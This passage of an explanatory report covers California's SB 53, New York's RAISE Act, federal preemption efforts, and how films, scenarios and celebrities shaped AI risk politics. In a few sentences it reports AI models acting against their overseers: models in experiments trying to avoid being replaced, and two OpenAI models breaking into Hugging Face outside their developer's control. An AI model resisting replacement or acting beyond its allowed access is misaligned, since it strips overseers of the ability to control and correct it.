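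Wiener reshaped SB 53 around the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis for lawmakers, shows that developers would no longer need to be able to shut a model down, only to disclose whether they could. The committee added yearly independent audits but delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow.

By September the audits had gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". They had:

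- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers;
- ended whistleblower protection for contractors;
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, and send summaries to the state in confidence.

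The law still requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, explicitly including incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also assess the danger from models they use only inside the company, which the EU's rules may not cover.

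California's incident-reporting requirement is weaker than it sounds, because loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures somebody. Apparently nobody was hurt when two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company probably had no duty to report it to the state unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 version of the bill had included property damage.

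The companies' positions had changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step", as KQED reported. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still opposed it. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill codified safety commitments that several developers had already made voluntarily. The law mostly required those companies to keep their commitments and publish the related documents. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that faces the strictest duties.

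### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that an earlier amendment had removed a requirement for independent audits. The bill still allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*.

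Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with something nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators refused at first, and the talks seemed to stall before legislative leaders won back some of their points. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

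The amended act closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but it is stricter in some places. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the department can add reporting requirements without new legislation, according to MultiState. That power may matter more than the fines that legislators gave up, if the department uses it.

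| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
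| Oversight | New board | Existing emergency services office | New office in the financial regulator |

California and New York kept the disclosure requirements in their AI laws but dropped provisions that could have stopped a release. A developer in either state can publish an assessment that its new model is dangerous and still release it, much as it could under Biden's order.

### Why the second attempt succeeded

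Growing public awareness is a poor explanation for what happened in California. A majority already favoured SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it. More Americans named AI unprompted as an extinction threat in 2025 than in 2024, but concern about it was lower in early 2025 than in late 2023. If public pressure had been decisive, the second bill should also have been stronger than the first.

The experts' report better explains why Newsom signed SB 53. He had said he wanted a policy based on evidence, and his own experts had supplied one, so a second veto would have meant rejecting their advice. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to their recommendations and quotes the report's leaders supporting it.

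But the report had limited influence on audits. The experts recommended third-party assessments, and the committee added audits to the bill to implement that recommendation, but legislators removed them because of industry opposition. The industry also prevailed in New York. Once California had a weaker law that leading companies could accept, Hochul could offer its text in place of the bill her legislature had passed.

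Company acceptance therefore best explains what the two laws contain, but it doesn't fully explain why they exist, because business groups would still have preferred no law. The report and the failed bill, SB 1047, were probably important to their passage. Newsom said SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers, and his veto message promised that California would "not abandon its responsibility". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written before the signing, also listed favourable polling among the reasons for optimism. Popular support may have made it awkward for Newsom to do nothing, without pushing him to do very much.

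The committee's analysis for legislators described the extinction statement of 2023 and experiments in which models tried to avoid being replaced. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups pointed to social media instead in a letter to Newsom. They wrote that if such rules had existed when social media began, "our children could be living in a safer, healthier world".

### The ten-year ban on state laws

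Congress can override state laws, and in 2025 it nearly did so before SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law. In May the House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Few people had noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

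Supporters of the ban argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, as did about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Children's groups, unions, artists' organisations and AI safety groups also campaigned against it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep the ban and tied it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, negotiated a compromise with him that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists. She then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

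Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. The ban was going to lose once the compromise collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many senators who voted against this ban would have accepted a different one.

The letters and statements suggest that catastrophic risk had little to do with the result. None of the main letters based its argument on human extinction or lost jobs. The attorneys general wrote about harms they already dealt with, including explicit deepfakes, deceptive political material and spam calls. The governors objected that Congress was taking away the states' right to protect their own people. Blackburn said the compromise would let big technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Her state is home to the country music industry and had already passed a law against using AI to imitate artists' voices. Greene came closest to raising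 catastrophic risk. Besides defending states' rights, she warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from a children's advocacy group, reports a survey of 1,022 voters in which 59% opposed the ban. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. When the question added that a ban could weaken protections for children online, 70% opposed it. That wording helps the campaigners, much as Binder's had helped the supporters of SB 1047, but a clear majority opposed the ban even when the question was plainer.

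The vote left California and New York free to pass their laws on catastrophic risk a few months later, largely thanks to people who were defending children, musicians and the powers of state government. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of the public route, because a law on catastrophic risk can survive without a large public following of its own if a federal override would also cancel popular laws. But that protection is weak, since Congress could spare the popular laws and cancel the rest.

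### Trump's order against state laws

In late 2025 Republican leaders considered putting a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, but again had to leave it out. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order instead. According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, its main parts were a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and pressure on states through federal funding. The order also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI rules but exempt state child safety laws. It did not call for a similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

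The order couldn't cancel any state law by itself, because only Congress or the courts can override a state statute. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised news organisations for reporting that it had. The order's effect depended on lawsuits and on how much states feared losing money. California had the most at stake, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

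Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) identified several ways the federal government might challenge such a law, including through the Federal Trade Commission. The March 2026 amendments may have made the act a less attractive target, since it's harder to complain about a patchwork of conflicting rules when the two main laws on frontier AI are so alike.

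ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after the order. In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado as the test case. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, so a ruling on it may not settle whether a state can require safety plans for frontier models.

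Opponents of preemption have started to mention catastrophe to voters. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, polled the Californian district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who favours overriding state AI laws. The group's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that majorities there opposed his efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic AI risk. The survey also covered chatbot safety and data centres, and in its press release the group blamed data centres for rising home energy bills.

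## Films, novels and scenarios

After California's legislature passed SB 1047, an industry group compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. A year earlier, one of President Biden's aides had said that a *Mission: Impossible* film added to the president's worries about AI. Stories like these can change what the public fears, what leaders do, and how seriously people take a real warning. These effects don't always occur together, since a film might frighten millions of people without changing any laws, or make an idea famous but also make it seem ridiculous.

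The effect on leaders is the easiest to check, because presidents and their staff leave diaries, memos and drafts behind.

### WarGames and computer security

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. Its teenage hero dials into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, thinks he has found a new game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next.

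At a meeting four days later about nuclear arms talks, Reagan described the plot at length to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could really break into the most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of computers and telecommunications.

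Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had been worried for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the military, had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and roam through it. Ware also helped the screenwriters of *WarGames*. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, they asked him whether the military would really leave a computer open to public phone lines, and he told them that some officers left a way in because they wanted to work from home at weekends. His warning reached a president through the film, 16 years after he first gave it.

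Kaplan credits the film with starting the process that led to NSDD-145, and government papers from the time support part of that account. The directive replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) shows that it continued the older programmes. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Its director (1983) reminded staff in November of that year that a military computer security centre had opened there just over two years earlier. So officials had a policy to revise and an organisation working on the problem before Reagan saw the film.

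The film may still have affected what the revision covered. A routing sheet attached to an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that a group rewriting the 1977 directive first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan's film night. The CIA official who wrote the sheet thought that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope, and reported that the NSA's new role was controversial. The timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the draft nor the sheet mentions *WarGames*. Officials had another reason to think about hackers that August, when newspapers were covering a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

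The president's interest didn't settle the matter either. Papers from the CIA (1983) show that its deputy director had computer security temporarily removed from the draft. By February 1984 the NSA had written a new version, which a CIA official complained contained "all the things we were against". The agencies spent months arguing over whether to act on Reagan's question, which suggests it did not amount to an order. The film probably got a known problem onto the president's agenda sooner, and the NSA then used the opportunity to seek a role it wanted.

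The directive didn't last long. It put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the government and gave it a role in protecting private ones, which alarmed members of Congress who didn't want a spy agency involved in domestic systems. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas got a law passed that overrode the directive and made a civilian agency responsible for unclassified federal computers. Kaplan reports that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. Hackers broke into government networks during Bill Clinton's presidency, and the danger shocked senior officials even though an earlier president had signed a directive about it.

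*WarGames* also influenced how Congress thought about computer crime. In 1984 a House committee explaining the need for a law against hacking cited the film as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. Legislators could take the film seriously because its central idea was true and experts could confirm it. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022), an official history, includes Reagan's reaction to the film but traces experts' awareness of the problem to the 1960s.

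### Reagan and The Day After

Four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched an advance tape from ABC of *The Day After*, a television drama in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* of 10 October that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." He concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war."

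On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and wrote that the administration would "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz was due to appear on ABC straight after the film. The people who hoped it would help the peace movement wanted viewers to draw nearly the opposite conclusion. American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, as planned.

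Some historians see a larger effect. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan had a genuine change of heart in late 1983 and began seeking better relations with the Soviet Union. According to a Hoover Institution review, Fischer attributes this to three events: the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner in September, *The Day After*, and a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war. Fischer found two other explanations less convincing, that Reagan wanted to look moderate in an election year and that his advisers had taken over Soviet policy. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* says it is hard to name a television programme that did more than the film to make the public and a president conscious of nuclear danger.

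Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him but weak evidence that it changed his policy. He had asked for the Pentagon's war plan in October 1981, two years before he saw the film, and he called the resulting briefing "most sobering". He had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. On the day of the briefing, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should reassure them, and that he and Shultz wanted to set up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. He didn't connect either idea to the film.

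Other frightening events happened around the same time. In early November the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, which practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, worried some Soviet leaders, and Reagan began to appreciate how much American behaviour alarmed them. With so many shocks in under three months, nobody can isolate the effect of one film. It may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but he would probably have made the same decisions that autumn without it.

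### Clinton's novel and Biden's film

A novel had a similar effect on Clinton. In 1998 he read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's thriller about an attack on New York with an engineered virus, and asked officials whether it was realistic. That April he met scientists to discuss biological weapons, and soon afterwards he proposed a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. But the government had been working on the threat since at least 1995, when a cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and Clinton signed a directive on terrorism.

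Biden's case is the weakest of the four, although it is the only one about AI. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed, who is the source of the story, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he now saw "plenty more to worry about", but he didn't claim that the film caused Biden's AI order.

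The film is very unlikely to have prompted the rule in Biden's executive order that AI companies share safety test results. Fortune (2023) notes that nobody has said exactly when Biden watched it, but it premiered on 12 July 2023. Nine days later, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that the administration was already developing an executive order, and that seven companies had promised to let outside experts test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hacking. Those promises took negotiation, and Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of four of the companies in May. The work that the rule built on was therefore well advanced when the film came out.

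Reed's account also suggests that real demonstrations impressed Biden more than the film did. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien link his concern about such fakes to a specific policy, the labelling of AI-generated content, but they don't link the Entity to any part of the order. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his science advisers. Reed had an obvious reason to mention the Tom Cruise film to a journalist, since it makes a better story than months of meetings.

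The order did apply to models that might evade human control, which is the part closest to the film's plot. But the companies' full commitments in July already included tests of whether a model could copy itself, so that worry didn't need to come from the film either.

### What films do to audiences

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which made it a good test of whether a film could change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast for *Before and After The Day After* (1986), and found almost no change in opinions about nuclear policy. Most viewers presumably already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible. The film didn't address whether more missiles or fewer would prevent one, and both Reagan and the peace campaigners could use it to support their positions.

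Climate change is a better comparison with AI, because the danger was less familiar and harder to picture. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows global warming bringing on a sudden ice age. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz reported a survey of 529 American adults taken after the film opened. Among those who had seen it, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see it, but the difference remained when Leiserowitz controlled for politics, age and other characteristics.

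About one American adult in ten saw the film in a cinema. Even if seeing it caused the whole 11-point difference, the film would have raised national concern by only about one point. An ordinary poll can't detect a change that small, and Leiserowitz found no national shift.

For the British study *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers in Norwich before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. The film made them more anxious about climate change and other environmental risks, at least for a while. But they had difficulty separating the science from the drama, and afterwards they rated extreme events caused by climate change as less likely than they had before. The film's impossible ice age may have made other predictions seem exaggerated too. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants a film to warn people about AI, because such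 a film could also raise concern about the subject while making people less convinced of the specific danger.

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, reports a survey experiment on fully autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". Respondents who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This is only a correlation, since people who dislike the idea of killer robots may notice and remember films about them. In the experimental part, Young and Carpenter gave some respondents subtle reminders of science fiction before asking for their views. These reminders had a more limited effect, which depended on how much science fiction people already watched. The subtitle answers the question "Yes and No", which is fair, since a lifetime of films may shape attitudes but a passing reference does little to someone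 who doesn't know the genre.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will give them longer lives, free them from work, satisfy their desires and give them power over others. They fear losing their humanity in the process, becoming obsolete, growing alienated from each other and facing a machine uprising.

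Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then described these eight outcomes to 1,078 people in Britain for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). Only two, easier lives and longer ones, produced more excitement than concern. Respondents were most familiar with stories about automation, followed by the idea that AI could become powerful enough to take control from humans. The survey shows that the idea of losing control of AI was widely known in Britain before ChatGPT existed. It can't show that fiction caused respondents' fears, which could also have come from their jobs, the news or their own reasoning.

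### The dispute over The Terminator

Most people who have seen the idea of AI escaping human control in a film probably saw it in *The Terminator*. In the 1984 film and its sequels, a military AI called Skynet decides that humans are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors. The director, James Cameron, said in 2023 that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. Some people worried about AI are grateful to him, because when a campaigner says that AI might escape human control, listeners can already picture it.

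Others in AI safety wish people had a different picture of the risk. Skynet attacks because it sees humans as enemies, but the usual argument about superintelligence doesn't require hostility. An AI could destroy humanity in pursuit of some other goal, because people were in the way or because it could use the resources they depend on. Skynet also needs metal bodies to do much of its killing. An actual AI could do great damage through computer networks or by persuading people to act for it, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so without robots. Someone who has learned about AI risk from *The Terminator* may conclude that there is nothing to worry about because a chatbot seems neither hostile nor armed.

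The British survey gives both sides some support. It found that the idea of losing control was familiar, but that a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

The Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted tests are the stronger evidence against relying on the film. In late 2022, 38 years after *The Terminator* came out, few participants named AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Nearly all of them must have known the story, but they evidently didn't think of it as a forecast. Most of the rise in awareness came later, when people could use powerful AI themselves and read about real models misbehaving. Fiction may have helped them understand that news, but it had not created much awareness on its own.

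It is harder to tell whether mockery does any damage. The trade group compared SB 1047 to science fiction only after the bill had passed, and Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing it. In the most famous case of mocking a policy with a film's name, critics called Reagan's plan for missile defences in space "Star Wars". Many people thought the plan was nutty, as Kaplan notes, but Reagan was determined to have it, and Congress spent billions of dollars on it. AI safety has rarely had a supporter that powerful, so ridicule could do it more harm, particularly among undecided politicians who are afraid of looking foolish.

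### AI 2027 and The AI Doc

In April 2025 a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario written as a thriller, with footnotes. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In the scenario, a fictional American company builds AI that speeds up its own research, China steals one of the models, and the two countries race each other. "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to make their AI safe, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

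In the scenario, the public plays much the same role as it would in the insider route. A leak to the press causes an outcry, and the government responds by joining the company's leaders on a small oversight committee. That committee, rather than voters, then decides whether to slow down.

In May 2025 Vice President Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also suggested that the pope might offer moral leadership on AI that the government could not.

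Vance's answer was more open than his speech in Paris three months earlier. But in July the administration published an AI plan about winning the race, and in December Trump signed the order against state AI laws. Vance had taken from the scenario the danger of losing to China, which is part of its plot and already worried him. Reagan had responded to *The Day After* in much the same way. He saw a city destroyed and concluded that the country needed its deterrent. A leader who learns about a catastrophe from a story still has to decide how to prevent it, and will probably turn first to the policy he already favours.

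*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* was aimed at a much wider audience. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for a film about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. In the film, he asks people who expect disaster, people who expect a golden age, and the heads of leading AI companies. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas in late March. Unlike *The Terminator*, it shows real scientists who are afraid, which ought to make it harder to dismiss as fantasy.

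Annenberg's two 2026 surveys fell on either side of most of the film's cinema run, and opinion on AI's effect on the country and on regulation barely changed between them. The film therefore had no large national effect on those two opinions, unless something else cancelled it out. It may still have affected the people who saw it, who would be too few to show up in a national survey, as the audience for *The Day After Tomorrow* was. Annenberg's two questions also didn't cover extinction, the fear that the film was most likely to change.

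## Celebrities and public statements on AI risk

Famous people have also warned about AI in their own names, though few of them know more about it than their audiences do. They can attract more attention than most scientists can. But people may notice a warning and not believe it, and even those who do may not get their government to act.

### Hawking and Musk

In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". On 2 December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the technology he used to speak, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The BBC remark is the one people still quote, but Gènéthique's *Hawking* (2014)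 points out that he had already raised the danger that May, in a joint article with other scientists.

News organisations around the world reported Hawking's warning, though not always seriously. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films. In *Stephen Hawking*, published in the magazine Dazed, Tsjeng (2014) joked that in another hundred years Siri might be harvesting readers' grandchildren "as fuel cells". Some experts were dismissive too. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 a Washington technology think tank gave its annual "Luddite Award" to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking as its leading examples.

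The warnings had a clearer effect on research. In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and that summer the Institute awarded about $7 million, most of it from him, to 37 projects on making AI safe and beneficial. That was a lot of money for such a small field, and Musk could provide it without persuading the public. Partly because he feared AI, he also helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, one of the companies that campaigners now want to restrain.

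Celebrity warnings seem to have had little effect on public awareness. Eight years after Hawking's interview, only 7% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction. But people did remember the quotes, and Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking’s 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces* shows Hawking's remark circulating again in September 2026, after an AI researcher resigned and issued his own warning. Famous quotes may have little effect for years and then become useful when events lead people to look for them.

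### What researchers know about endorsements

Nobody has measured how many people Hawking convinced. The best estimates of celebrity influence come from elections, where researchers can count votes.

The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore studied Oprah Winfrey's support for Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They used local sales of Winfrey's magazine and the books she recommended to estimate where she had the most influence. Obama did better in those places, even after controlling for other differences, and the same measures didn't predict support for earlier candidates. They estimated that Winfrey won him about a million votes, with a plausible range of roughly 400,000 to 1.6 million. That could have mattered in such a close contest. But Winfrey was asking people to choose between two Democrats with similar policies, which is much easier than changing their minds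 about whether a technology could kill them.

A celebrity's post can draw attention without producing the result the celebrity wants. In October 2018, Taylor Swift endorsed two Democrats in Tennessee and urged her followers to register to vote. Vote.org counted about 65,000 registrations nationwide in the next 24 hours, though some people would have registered anyway because deadlines in several states, including Tennessee, were days away. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican Senate candidate Swift opposed, won by almost 11 points.

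In September 2024 Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and linked to the government's voting website. About 406,000 people followed the link within 24 hours, but the site only directs people to their state's registration system, so the figure doesn't count registrations. In an ABC News/Ipsos poll that month, 6% said the endorsement made them more likely to vote for Harris, 13% said less likely and 81% said it made no difference. The poll shows little sign that the endorsement persuaded many people, though people aren't good at judging what influences them.

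Advertising research suggests that celebrity endorsements work better when the celebrity suits the subject. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Johannes Knoll and Jörg Matthes combined 46 studies with about 10,000 participants. The effects on attitudes ranged from strongly positive, for male actors who were a good match for what they endorsed, to strongly negative, for female models who were a poor match. Celebrity endorsements were also less effective than quality seals and awards. Most of these studies dealt with products, so they're only a rough guide to AI, but they suggest that an actor is more persuasive about AI copying voices without permission than about superintelligence, and that Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize may persuade people more than an actor's fame.

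Celebrities may have more influence on politicians than on the public. Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson found that two thirds of people surveyed couldn't link any celebrity to any of seven well-known charities. Yet people in politics and business believed that celebrities influenced the public, so they met with them and took their causes more seriously. If that is right, a famous supporter can help an insider campaign even when few voters notice.

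### Hollywood's letter to Newsom

On 24 September 2024, more than 125 entertainers published a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic harm from AI. The signatories included the directors Ava DuVernay and J.J. Abrams, the producer Shonda Rhimes, and the actors Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Jessica Chastain. The Verge described the entertainers' support as the first organised celebrity effort for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

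According to The Verge, which cited a person in touch with the celebrities, one of the signatories wrote the letter. Who recruited the others is less clear. The bill already had an organised coalition behind it. According to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, the group and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had sent Newsom similar letters. By the end of the campaign, the coalition included more than 180 artists.

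The signatories, who included *Star Wars* actor Mark Hamill and a director of films in the series, expected two objections. The first was that they were only protecting themselves. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* quotes their response: "This bill is not about protecting artists—it's about protecting everyone." The second was that the danger was fictional. According to Government Technology, they answered that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction", and that many leading engineers and academics now took them seriously.

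They also reminded Newsom that they supported him and had voted for him. It was a weak threat, because he couldn't run for governor again and Hollywood Democrats were unlikely to become Republicans over an AI bill.

The letter led entertainment outlets to cover a bill that had mostly interested technology reporters, and stories described a fight between Hollywood and Silicon Valley. But Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. The letter may have made him more eager to promise another bill, but the legislature's large majorities for SB 1047 may also have done so, and he did not credit the actors in anything he said.

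Newsom had done much more to help performers with their own problems. Deadline reported that he had already signed two bills protecting them from AI, one of which strengthened their contract rights over digital copies of themselves. Newsom could support Hollywood on these bills without agreeing with it about catastrophe, because they addressed an easily understood harm, had the backing of an organised union, and threatened far less of the AI industry's business.

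### Self-interest over copyright and likeness

Entertainers have a financial reason to dislike AI companies. A month after the SB 1047 letter, thousands of artists, including members of ABBA and Radiohead, signed a protest calling the unlicensed use of their work to train AI a "major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods (Fortune, 2024). In 2025 more than 400 entertainers asked the American government not to weaken copyright for AI companies. The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection* lists Ava DuVernay and Mark Ruffalo among them, both of whom had also signed the SB 1047 letter. British actors including Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet demanded action on deepfakes in November 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*.

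SB 1047 would have done nothing for copyright, so a sceptic would be unfair to dismiss the letter about it as the work of people who would sign anything that AI companies opposed. Self-interest doesn't make a warning false either, and DuPont's interest in selling substitutes for CFCs helped to protect the ozone layer. The greater risk is that someone who hears dozens of actors complain about AI, mostly about stolen work, will assume that a letter about mass casualties is part of the same dispute.

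### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". This demand is much stronger than that of the pause letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months, because the ban has no end date. The statement also gives the public a formal role in deciding whether anyone may build superintelligence, although it doesn't explain how to measure buy-in.

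Its signatories came from an unusually wide range of backgrounds. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative commentators Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden. Other signatories included the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Gizmodo also lists former members of Congress from both parties and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, signed too.

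News organisations chose very different names for their headlines. The Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) began with the royal couple, while Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) began with Bannon and Beck. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, also reported the statement, and its readers would probably have paid less attention to an appeal from scientists and liberal actors. For campaigners, this is the best argument for recruiting celebrities from different political camps, since a Republican who sees Bannon's name, or a Democrat who sees Rice's, has less reason to dismiss the issue as the other side's cause.

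The number of signatures rose quickly:

| Source | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* | More than 700 |
| The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* | More than 1,000 |
| The Daily Beast | More than 2,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, in its newsletter | More than 15,000 |
| Turning Point USA | More than 29,000 |
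| Center for AI Safety | More than 50,000 |
| The statement's own page, later | 71,390 |

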